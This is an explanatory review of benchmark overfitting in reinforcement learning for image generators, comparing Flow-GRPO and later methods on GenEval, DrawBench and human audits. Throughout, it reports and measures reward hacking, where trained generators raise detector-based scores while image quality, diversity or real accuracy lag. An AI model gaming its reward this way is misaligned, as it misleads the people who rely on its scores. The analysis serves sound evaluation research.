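# Benchmark overfitting in reinforcement learning for image generation: checkable rewards and human preference

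## What is rewarded, and what is tested, when an image generator is trained by reinforcement learning?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers first train the model on a large collection of captioned images. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes pictures, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The scores often come from a fixed rule, such as whether the picture contains as many objects as the prompt asked for, and researchers often report progress on a benchmark that applies the same rule. The benchmark score can then rise by more than the ability it is meant to measure, a problem called benchmark overfitting.

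*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available model, on prompts like "a photo of four giraffes". The reward depended on whether an object detector found the right objects in the right number, colours and places, and accuracy on the matching benchmark rose from 63% to 95%. A designer might ask the same model for a film poster showing four bank robbers in a car at dusk, with a title across the top and the grain of a 1970s print. The count still matters, but so do the faces, lettering, light and composition, which the reward didn't measure. The benchmark score therefore doesn't show whether training would make the poster better, worse or neither.

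### From noise to picture, and from score to training

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow models, and both start from random noise. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to a real image and teach a neural network to recover the original, using the caption as a guide. The trained model makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*).

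A flow model rests on the same idea with simpler arithmetic. Call a real image $x_0$ and a sample of noise $x_1$. The partly noised picture at time $t$ is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and the network learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. Generation runs this backwards from $t=1$ to $t=0$, in 40 steps for the model that Liu and colleagues used. Nothing in this objective counts giraffes. The network pays for its average error in predicting a direction, and it can do well on that average while it draws five giraffes for a caption that asked for four.

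Reinforcement learning adds a cost for the fifth giraffe. The method in *Flow-GRPO* is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers first developed for language models. For each prompt the model makes a group of pictures, a scorer gives each finished picture $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the training computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

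If two of the eight pictures in a group show four giraffes, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25, and $A$ is about 1.7 for each correct picture and about −0.6 for each of the others. Training then adjusts the network to make the denoising steps that produced the two correct pictures more probable and the steps that produced the other six less probable. Only finished pictures are scored, so each step is credited or blamed according to the $A$ of the picture it led to.

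An ordinary flow model always follows the same path once the starting noise is fixed, so reinforcement learning has no alternative steps to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore add a little randomness at each step during training. They also use a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original model's behaviour.

GRPO needs just a number from the scorer, so a pass or fail is enough. Some other methods need a scorer with usable gradients. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for example, improves a generator by passing gradients from the scoring model back into one of its last denoising steps. With GRPO, training receives nothing from the scorer except the number. If the scorer checks only for four giraffes and all eight pictures show four, all eight rewards are equal and don't push the generator in any direction, even if one picture is lovely and the other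 seven are ugly.

### Rules and fitted preferences

A rule-based reward uses a fixed rule, often applied to the output of an object detector or character-recognition software. With a detector, the rule checks which objects appear, how many there are, and their colours and positions. With character recognition, it compares the text read from the image with the text quoted in the prompt, so a sign with one wrong letter earns more than one full of gibberish.

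A preference reward comes from a model that researchers have fitted to people's judgments of images. ImageReward is a well-documented example. Xu and colleagues took prompts from real users, with four to nine images for each. Trained annotators rated every image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the images from best to worst. Two months of this gave 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. The model $f$ learns to give the better image of a pair the higher score, by minimising

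$$-\log \sigma\big(f(\text{prompt}, \text{better}) - f(\text{prompt}, \text{worse})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. On comparisons that it had not seen, ImageReward picked the image that people preferred about 65% of the time. That sounds poor until one learns that two annotators agreed with each other about as often.

The other preference rewards in wide use differ mainly in the underlying network and the amount of data. PickScore fine-tunes CLIP, a network that matches images to text, on about 500,000 choices that users made between pairs of images. HPSv2 also builds on CLIP, while HPSv3 uses a larger vision-language model and about a million pairs, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026). UnifiedReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned to give scores that cover both looks and faithfulness to the prompt. All of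 them return one number for the whole picture, so a high score doesn't show whether it came from the colours or the correct number of objects.

Rules appeal to researchers partly because human annotation is expensive. For *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,600 to annotate 1,200 images five times each, or three dollars an image. Reinforcement learning uses images much faster. In a recent training recipe from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), each step scores 48 groups of 24 images, which at crowdworker prices would cost about as much as the whole *GenEval* annotation study. Rule-checking software costs almost nothing to run and gives the same image the same score each time. A preference model shares both advantages, but a rule also provides a reason for the score, such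 as that the image shows three giraffes instead of four.

The other attraction is that reinforcement learning has worked very well for language models on mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of code that checks whether a text uses a given word at least three times, a result nobody will dispute.

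The parallel with checking code is imperfect. "The number of giraffes equals four" is an exact rule, but a neural network has to count the giraffes from the pixels before the rule can apply, and that network makes mistakes. Li and colleagues argue that the rewards in use for following image instructions all come from learned evaluators, including detectors, and that models in training exploit the evaluators' errors. Their alternative uses Python functions with no learned part, which pick out regions of colour by fixed thresholds, sort them by outline into circles, squares and triangles, and measure where they lie. This is much closer to checking code, but it can only mark scenes of coloured shapes on a plain background, and no one has a comparable function for objects such as giraffes.

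### How GenEval marks a picture

GenEval is the most common benchmark in this literature, both as a test and as a reward. Ghosh and colleagues built it from 553 prompts in six tasks. Each prompt is a template filled with random choices from 80 kinds of object, ten colours, the numbers two to four, and four positions (above, below, left of, right of).

| Task | Prompts | Template | Condition for a pass |
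|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a [object] | The detector finds the object |
| Two object | 99 | a photo of a [object A] and a [object B] | It finds both |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of [number] [object]s | It finds exactly that number |
| Colors | 94 | a photo of a [colour] [object] | It finds the object, and the colour matches |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a [object A] [position] a [object B] | It finds both, in the right relation |
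| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a [colour A] [object A] and a [colour B] [object B] | It finds both, each in its own colour |

The model being tested generates four images for each prompt. Mask2Former, an object detector trained on the everyday photographs in the COCO dataset, then draws a box and an outline around each object it recognises. It normally keeps objects detected with confidence above 0.3. Ghosh and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.9 for the counting task because the detector tended to detect too many objects when several of the same kind appeared together.

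To check colour, the software then crops the image to the object's box, paints everything outside the object's outline grey, and passes the result to CLIP, which picks the best match among descriptions such as "a photo of a red bicycle" and "a photo of a blue bicycle". Grey is not one of the ten colours, partly so that it can serve as the background.

Position is plain geometry on the boxes. Object B counts as right of object A if the centre of its box lies further right by more than a tenth of the two boxes' combined width:

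$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

If a dog is 100 pixels wide and a bench is 200 pixels wide, their centres must be more than 30 pixels apart. The margin exists because people don't see two overlapping objects as side by side.

Each picture then passes or fails as a whole. The benchmark averages the passes within each task and then averages the six task scores, so a model that fails every position prompt and passes everything else gets 0.83. Outside the counting task, extra objects don't lower the score, so a picture with three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop". Beauty, lighting and style affect the score only if they confuse the detector. In 2023 the best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested scored 0.61. *PromptRL* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, reaches 0.97.

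When Liu and colleagues used GenEval as a reward, they generated training prompts with the benchmark's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that only swapped the order of the two objects. The model therefore can't have memorised the test prompts from this training, but the training used the same templates and the same detector as the test.

### Tests without a rule

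The usual set of open-ended prompts is DrawBench, which Saharia and colleagues published with Google's Imagen model. It has 200 prompts in 11 categories. GenEval also tests three of these (colours, counting and position). The others include misspelt words, rare words, quoted text, long descriptions and odd requests such as "A panda making latte art" or "A medieval painting of the wifi not working." In the original procedure, a rater sees eight pictures from one model beside eight from another and says which set is of higher quality and which better represents the text. The rater can answer "I am indifferent" to either question.

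Later papers often use DrawBench's prompts without its human raters. The DrawBench figures in *Flow-GRPO*, for instance, come from automatic measures, including ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward. A "DrawBench result" may therefore involve no human ratings.

Blind comparison by people using their own prompts is the test closest to ordinary use. On the Arena leaderboard, a public website, users type a request, see pictures from two models without knowing which is which, and vote. Ban, Hsu and colleagues tested their trained models this way. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, though the figure depends on how ties are counted. Arena prompts look little like GenEval's. Ban, Xie and colleagues found a median length of 393 characters in a random sample of 10,000 prompts from the site, whereas "a photo of four giraffes" has 24. The harder set they selected from the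 same source includes commercial design, the category that film posters belong to.

People's votes, unlike GenEval, reflect how good a picture looks as well as how closely it follows the prompt, and looks seem to weigh heavily. In the same study, the model recraft-v4 ranked 29th in the users' votes but fourth of eleven on a detailed checklist of whether the picture contained what the prompt requested.

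### Overfitting, hacking and drift

Benchmark overfitting is a gain on a benchmark that exceeds the gain in the ability it is meant to measure, so whether a model has overfitted depends on which ability that is. If GenEval is meant to measure counting, colouring and placing objects, the fair test is whether the model also does these better on other kinds of prompts, and a flat win rate in users' votes proves little by itself. If a paper offers the GenEval score as evidence of a better image generator in general, users' votes are the right test. Overfitting in either sense can occur even when the detector is accurate. The model may draw four giraffes every time on a template prompt and still draw five robbers on a poster that should have four.

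The risk of overfitting is greatest when a model is tested on the same reward it was trained on, which is common. Ban, Xie and colleagues complain that work in this field typically reports progress on the same family of rewards used in training, and that such a test mainly shows how well the model has fitted its training signal. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026), for example, trains on a preference reward, PickScore, and also includes it in the evaluation.

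*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal in a way that makes performance on the true goal worse. A model would be hacking its reward if it learned to draw four giraffe-like smears that the detector accepts but people find repellent. Overfitting doesn't require this harm, because the benchmark score can rise while a poster made by the model stays exactly as good as before. Reward hacking can also happen on a reward that is never published as a benchmark.

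*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "benchmark drift" for what happens when a benchmark's judge stays fixed while image models change. Drift can occur without any training on the benchmark. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, and its verdicts were checked on images from 2023 or earlier. A newer model may draw four giraffes correctly but in a way the detector fails to recognise, and GenEval now scores several recent models well below their human ratings. This kind of drift makes scores too low, while overfitting makes them too high, and both can affect the same score at once.

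## How large is the gap between benchmark gains and gains on open-ended prompts?

Flow-GRPO gives the clearest measurement, because Liu and colleagues trained one model on three rewards in separate runs and scored every result on the same DrawBench prompts. Training on GenEval's rule raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, which is 86% of the possible gain. On DrawBench, the same run achieved between 3% and 55% of the improvement from training on a preference reward, depending on the measure, and two measures of image quality fell slightly.

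### How the training worked

Liu and colleagues weighted GenEval's six tasks in their training prompts by how badly the original model did on each. For every seven position prompts, they used five on counting, three on attribute binding, one on colours and one on two objects. They used none on single objects, where the model already scored 0.98. Position, the model's worst task at 0.24, made up about 41% of the training prompts.

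For each prompt the model made 24 pictures, using 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster. Fewer steps blur details and shift colours, but these flaws have a limited effect on training because GRPO relies only on which pictures score above the group's average.

Flow-GRPO also adds randomness to each step, so that training has alternatives to compare. An ordinary flow model goes from time $t$ to the slightly earlier time $t-h$ by subtracting $h\,v$, where $v$ is the direction that the network predicts. Flow-GRPO's step is

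$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\hat{x}_1$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture. The last term adds noise and the term before it removes a little extra to balance it, so in theory the pictures at each stage have the same distribution as before. The amount of randomness is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a = 0.7$. At $a = 0.1$ the model explored too little and its reward rose slowly. Far too much noise spoiled the pictures, so they earned no reward.

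Each step now has a probability, and training can raise or lower it. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a step under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that made the picture. For a picture with advantage $A$ (its reward relative to the group, as defined earlier), training maximises the average over all steps of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

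The clipping stops the credit for a good step from growing once $\rho$ passes $1+\delta$, so that one batch of pictures can't move the model very far. The KL penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$ limits how far the model moves in total. For these noisy steps, the penalty is proportional to $\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, the squared difference between the directions that the trained and original networks predict. Liu and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ to 0.04 for the GenEval and text runs and to 0.01 for the PickScore run.

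### Which pictures the rules reward

The training reward is finer than the benchmark's pass or fail. For counting prompts it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects that the detector finds and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and, to keep the arithmetic short, the group has only four pictures, with 3, 4, 4 and 6 giraffes. They earn 0.75, 1, 1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.21, which gives advantages of about −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 and −1.51.

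Training pushes the model strongly away from the picture of six giraffes and only weakly away from the picture of three. It reinforces the two correct pictures equally, even if one is sharp and the other blurry.

For prompts about position or colour, a picture gets part of the reward if it has the right number of objects, and the rest if their position or colour is also right.

The second run trained the model to write. GPT-4o produced 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, all asking for a sign that says something, and software read the text in each picture. The reward is

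$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

where $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the text in the picture into the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that should read "BANK" and reads "BAMK" earns 0.75. The lettering can be elegant or hideous as long as the software can read it.

The third run used PickScore as its reward. It is the natural comparison for the other two because it uses the same base model and training method and differs only in the type of reward.

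### The scores on DrawBench

Liu and colleagues used five automatic measures. The Aesthetic score predicts how attractive a picture is, and DeQA measures distortions and damaged texture. The other three, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward, are preference models. Higher scores are better on all five.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on its own task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
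|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | With | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| GenEval | Without | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Text | With | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| Text | Without | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| PickScore | With | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |
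| PickScore | Without | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |

The two GenEval runs are the most telling because both reached 0.95 on GenEval but differed on the preference and quality measures. With the KL penalty, the model ended slightly better than the original on the preference measures and slightly worse on the two quality measures. Without the penalty, it ended worse on all five, and DeQA dropped from 4.07 to 2.77.

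The text runs show a milder version of the same pattern. In the PickScore runs, removing the penalty barely changed the five measures, but the pictures converged on a single style and were nearly identical across random seeds. Each measure scores one picture at a time, so it can't detect this loss of variety.

### A yardstick for gains in different units

A gain of 0.32 on GenEval and a gain of 0.16 on ImageReward are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. The PickScore run provides a reference point because it shows how far the same method could move the same model on these measures when the reward came from people's preferences. The table below uses the runs with the KL penalty.

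| DrawBench measure | Gain, GenEval run | Gain, text run | Gain, PickScore run | GenEval run as share of PickScore run | Text run as share of PickScore run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 39% | 20% |
| UnifiedReward | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 55% | 27% |
| PickScore | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 3% | 8% |

The 3% may be unreliable because the PickScore run trained on PickScore, so its gain of 1.19 may be inflated for the same reason that a GenEval gain may be. The ImageReward and UnifiedReward rows are fairer because none of the three runs trained on those measures. But both measures, like PickScore, come from human judgments of images, and Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps with the evaluation measures. The true shares may therefore be somewhat higher than 39% and 55%.

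The PickScore run also gave the KL penalty only a quarter of the weight it had in the GenEval run, which left the PickScore model freer to move away from its starting point. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the GenEval run's DrawBench scores got worse when it had no penalty.

Even the larger gain on DrawBench, from preference training, is fairly modest. ImageReward's training formula converts a difference in score into a predicted chance that a person prefers one picture to the other. By this rough conversion, people would prefer the GenEval-trained model's pictures to the original model's about 54% of the time (a difference of 0.16), which is little better than chance. For the preference-trained model, the figure is about 60% (a difference of 0.41).

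*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) independently rescored the three models that the Flow-GRPO team had released. The GenEval-trained model gained 48% as much as the PickScore-trained model on ImageReward, 44% as much on UnifiedReward and 15% as much on PickScore. On HPSv2.1, a preference model that Flow-GRPO neither trained on nor reported, GenEval training lowered the score from 0.279 to 0.274, while PickScore training raised it to 0.316. The percentages differ by about ten points from those based on Flow-GRPO's own scores, but both sets of scores put the GenEval-trained model's gain at around half of the PickScore-trained model's or less.

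Zheng and colleagues also found a gap in the other direction. The model trained on PickScore scored higher on the preference measures, but its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.54, meaning it got worse at drawing the right objects in the right places.

Part of the gap would exist even if the entire GenEval gain were real skill. Position rose from 0.24 to 0.99 and counting from 0.50 to 0.95, and these two tasks account for 64% of the total rise. Two of DrawBench's eleven categories cover them. A model that learned only to count perfectly would gain a great deal on GenEval and little on DrawBench. The DrawBench averages can't show how much of the gap comes from this difference in prompts and how much from skills failing to transfer. Tests on new objects and other composition prompts can separate the two, and Liu and colleagues ran some, with good results.

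### Was there "very little reward hacking"?

Liu and colleagues' figures mostly support their conclusion that the KL penalty limits reward hacking, which they define as a rise in reward at the cost of image quality or diversity. With the penalty, the GenEval run lost 0.14 on the Aesthetic score and 0.06 on DeQA, while all three preference measures rose. Without it, DeQA fell by 1.30. They acknowledge that the penalty makes training longer and that some prompts still show hacking. These results don't rule out benchmark overfitting, which can happen without any loss of quality.

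The claim is weaker on diversity. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated 64 pictures for each prompt and measured how much they differed. Their measure, DreamSim diversity, is the average distance between pairs of pictures according to a network that imitates human judgments of similarity. On GenEval prompts, a Flow-GRPO model with a GenEval score of 0.95 had a diversity of 0.155, compared with 0.302 for the original model. On DrawBench, the Flow-GRPO model had a diversity of 0.189, compared with 0.274 for the original.

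Some of the loss of diversity on GenEval prompts was presumably intended. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, pictures that all show four are less varied than pictures that show anywhere from two to seven. This explanation is weaker for DrawBench, where diversity fell by 31% on prompts that the training never used. A designer who asks for ten versions of a poster would have a narrower choice. Passaro and colleagues point out that ImageReward and PickScore would not reflect this.

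Researchers also disagree about what the KL penalty does. Liu and colleagues say its effect isn't just that of stopping training early, because the Flow-GRPO run with the penalty reached the same GenEval score as the run without it (0.95) and produced much better pictures. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking once their rewards are comparable. That paper describes the similarity qualitatively, whereas the Flow-GRPO comparison has five measures at an equal GenEval score, so the Flow-GRPO evidence is stronger for the GenEval reward.

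The penalty has limits, however. Passaro and colleagues varied its strength in RAM, a faster training method from *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* by Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026). At a GenEval score of 0.95, tripling the penalty raised diversity on GenEval prompts only from 0.163 to 0.184, far below the original 0.302. When they increased the penalty slightly further, the model no longer reached 0.95.

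### Later records

Several methods have since passed 0.95 with the same base model. Most of their developers also report DrawBench results, so the same comparison can be made for those methods, each against its own PickScore run. OP-GRPO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves its best pictures and trains on them again. DGPO (*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization*, 2025) contrasts the better pictures in each group with the worse ones and needs no added noise.

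| Method | GenEval | ImageReward on DrawBench | PickScore on DrawBench | Share of preference run's gain (ImageReward) | Share of preference run's gain (PickScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.87 → 1.03 | 22.34 → 22.37 | 39% | 3% |
| OP-GRPO | 0.96 | 0.92 → 1.13 | 22.18 → 22.42 | 54% | 19% |
| DGPO | 0.97 | 0.87 → 1.08 | 22.34 → 22.41 | 47% | 4% |
| RAM | 0.97 | 0.82 → 1.19 | 22.40 → 22.52 | 69% | 8% |
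| DiffusionNFT, GenEval reward only | 0.98 | Not reported | Not reported | – | – |

The gap on ImageReward has narrowed, most of all with RAM, which also left the two quality measures almost unchanged. On PickScore, the gain from GenEval training is still a small fraction of the gain from preference training. All three later methods with DrawBench results scored at least slightly higher than Flow-GRPO on the preference measures, but OP-GRPO scored slightly lower on the two quality measures.

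These numbers are rough. The first ImageReward figure in each row is for the same untrained model, yet it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92. The first PickScore figures vary by 0.22, about seven times Flow-GRPO's gain of 0.03. Differences in settings should mostly cancel out within a row, but the papers give no margins of error for these scores, so the 0.03 gain is best read as no change.

Zheng and colleagues report the highest GenEval score, 0.98, for a model trained on the GenEval reward alone, but they give no open-ended results for it. Their DrawBench figures come from a different model, trained on five rewards, including two preference models. It scored 0.94 on GenEval and 1.49 on ImageReward. That combination is impressive, but it doesn't show how training on the GenEval reward alone affects results on open-ended prompts.

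Bergmeister and colleagues supplied some of the missing results by retraining DiffusionNFT on GenEval themselves. Their version scored 0.95 on GenEval, the same as Flow-GRPO, but its ImageReward of 0.30 and PickScore of 21.59 were well below the original model's 0.82 and 22.40.

The comparison is harsher than it looks because of classifier-free guidance, in which the generator predicts each step both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Guidance usually gives better pictures, but DiffusionNFT trains and runs without it. Zheng and colleagues report that the original model without guidance scores only −0.58 on ImageReward and 0.24 on GenEval. The retrained model improved on both scores. But people normally use the original model with guidance, and for them switching to the retrained model would mean better GenEval scores and worse DrawBench scores. The headline claim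 that DiffusionNFT raises GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 also uses the unguided model as its baseline. Compared with the guided model, the rise is from 0.63 to 0.98.

The amount of training also mattered. Zhang and colleagues scored OP-GRPO partway through its GenEval run and at its best. Between the two points, GenEval rose from 0.88 to 0.96, but three of the five other measures fell. ImageReward dropped from 1.21 to 1.13, and the Aesthetic score and DeQA fell a little. PickScore and UnifiedReward rose slightly.

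Automatic measures may also miss damage that people can see. The DGPO paper says that Flow-GRPO's image quality "degrades seriously", based on images generated from GenEval-style prompts. Yet the same paper reports nearly equal scores on DeQA, which is meant to detect damaged images: 4.01 for Flow-GRPO and 4.03 for DGPO. Because the paper promotes a rival method, its examples may be selective. The damage may also be worst on prompts like those used in training, in which case the DrawBench scores would miss it.

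The gap is widest for text rendering. Bergmeister and colleagues trained the same base model on the text reward with three methods, RAM, DiffusionNFT and AWM. All three scored 0.96 or 0.97 on that reward, above Flow-GRPO's 0.92. On DrawBench, RAM's ImageReward fell from 0.82 to 0.44. DiffusionNFT ended at −0.97 and AWM at −0.85, both lower than the untrained model scores even without guidance. The paper's introduction says that RAM reaches its results "without reward hacking or visible quality degradation", which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.38. Its discussion of the results acknowledges that the text reward favors legibility over beauty, and that stopping RAM earlier gives better pictures with less accurate text.

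## Can a benchmark score near 100% be taken at face value?

The GenEval scores reported so far, from 0.63 to 0.98, all depend on one object detector. In December 2025 Kamath and colleagues compared its results with human judgments and found that it fails many pictures that people accept. By their figures, a flawless model whose pictures resembled those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image would score only about 0.85. A score of 0.95 therefore can't simply mean that 95% of the pictures are right.

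### The audit

Kamath and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2025 on all 553 GenEval prompts, with one picture per prompt. They also tested six of the models on rewritten prompts, which expand the template into a full description. For example, "two backpacks" becomes a black and a navy backpack side by side on a wooden floor. This produced 14 sets of pictures. Three annotators labeled each picture, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

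The annotators judged separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so a picture with badly formed objects could still count as correct. The majority view decided the result, and all three annotators agreed on 85% of the pictures. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Detector | People | Detector, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
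|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

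For the two oldest models, the detector's score was within about 3 points of the human score. For Gemini, it was 17.7 points too low with the original prompts and 14.6 points too low with rewritten ones. Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points over earlier models, which are much smaller than the detector's errors on Gemini.

The detector also ranked the models differently than people did. With rewritten prompts, people scored the last four models in the table within 2 points of each other, too close to separate with 553 pictures each. The detector's scores for the same four span 7.6 points, and it put Qwen-Image first, although people scored it lowest of the four.

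GenEval was nearly saturated when people judged the images. All four models scored at least 94.8% with rewritten prompts, including Flux.1-dev, which dates from August 2024. Rewriting alone raised Flux.1-dev's score from 73.1% to 95.3%, so much of what had looked like a lack of skill was due to the wording of the prompts.

### Why the detector fails good pictures

GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, whose photographs show things in their usual places. Dining tables in COCO mostly appear from above, with chairs or people around them. Bagel generated a dining table that the detector labelled a bench, so GenEval failed the picture, although it passed one by the much older Stable Diffusion 2.1. For "a toothbrush above a bus", Bagel put the toothbrush in the right place, but the detector labelled it a bird. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms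 and hands, while its birds are in the sky.

The rules applied after detection cause further errors. The colour check works badly for objects with holes, because the software doesn't grey out all of the background.

The position rule can fail a correct picture even when the detector finds every object. For example, a picture might show a suitcase under a table, seen straight on, with both standing on the floor. If the table is 100 pixels high and the suitcase is 80, the centres of their boxes are 50 and 40 pixels above the floor. The picture fails because the centres are only 10 pixels apart vertically, and the gap must be more than a tenth of the objects' combined height, which is 18 pixels here. Any suitcase at least two-thirds as tall as the table would fail for the same reason.

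Kamath and colleagues attribute the widening gap to what they define as benchmark drift. Newer models train on more data, some of it synthetic, and their images have become less like those the detector learned from. This probably explains part of the widening, but some of it would have happened anyway.

When GenEval came out, it agreed with people on 83% of the pictures checked. Suppose it were right 83% of the time on every picture, whichever model drew it. Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 42.5% of its pictures correct, would then score

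$$0.425 \times 0.83 + 0.575 \times 0.17 \approx 0.45$$

Here the wrong pictures that slip through make up for the correct ones that the detector rejects. Gemini with rewritten prompts would score

$$0.967 \times 0.83 + 0.033 \times 0.17 \approx 0.81$$

Gemini makes hardly any wrong pictures that the detector could mistakenly accept, so little offsets the correct pictures it mistakenly rejects. The actual scores were 0.448 and 0.821. A detector with constant accuracy could therefore produce nearly the whole change between these two models, because the later one makes more correct pictures.

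However, constant detector accuracy can't explain the difference between Flux.1-dev's and Qwen-Image's scores. People rated their rewritten-prompt pictures almost equally, so a detector with constant accuracy would give both about 0.80. The real detector gave them 0.796 and 0.872, so its accuracy evidently varies between models, which matters a good deal for scores near 100%.

### What a score of 0.95 implies

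Let $p$ be the share of a model's pictures that are correct, $a$ the share of correct pictures that the detector accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong pictures that it accepts. The observed score is

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The audit gives $s$ and $p$ but not $a$ or $b$. For a good model, we can still estimate $a$ closely, because few of its pictures are wrong. Gemini with rewritten prompts has $s = 0.821$ and $p = 0.967$. If the detector accepted none of the wrong pictures, $a$ would be $0.821/0.967 = 0.85$. If it accepted all of them, $a$ would be $(0.821-0.033)/0.967 = 0.81$. The true value is surely closer to $0.85$.

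A flawless model has $p = 1$, so its score equals $a$. Such a model would score between 0.81 and 0.85 if its pictures were as hard for the detector to read as Gemini's. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.84 for Flux.1-dev, 0.89 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.91 for Bagel, and 0.92 for both Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, all with rewritten prompts.

As long as the detector accepts correct pictures at least as readily as wrong ones, the score $s$ can't be higher than $a$, the share of correct pictures it accepts. Flow-GRPO's 0.95 therefore means that the detector accepted at least 95% of that model's correct pictures, and DiffusionNFT's 0.98 means at least 98%. None of the six models with rewritten prompts came near these rates. Whatever else the training did, it seems to have produced pictures that suit the detector unusually well.

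The detector's errors could inflate a gain considerably. If a model draws 90% of its pictures correctly, and the detector accepts 85% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the model scores 0.775. If training then makes the correct pictures easier to recognize, so that the detector accepts 98% of them, the score rises to 0.892 even though the model still draws 90% of its pictures correctly.

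Scores for commercial models fit this account. *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists GenEval scores of 0.84 for Seedream 4.0 and GPT-Image-1 and 0.83 for Nano Banana Pro, a successor to the Gemini model in the audit. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that all three models are clearly worse at drawing simple objects than a GenEval-trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is hard to believe.

The argument has two limits. First, the audit included no model known to have trained on GenEval's reward, so it doesn't show how people would judge pictures from a model that scores 0.95. Second, a picture that is easy for a detector to read may also be correct. Both a detector and a person can easily count four giraffes standing apart in plain daylight, for example. The formula shows that the detector's acceptance rate must be high, but it doesn't determine the true share of correct pictures, which could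 well be 0.97 for a model that scores 0.95.

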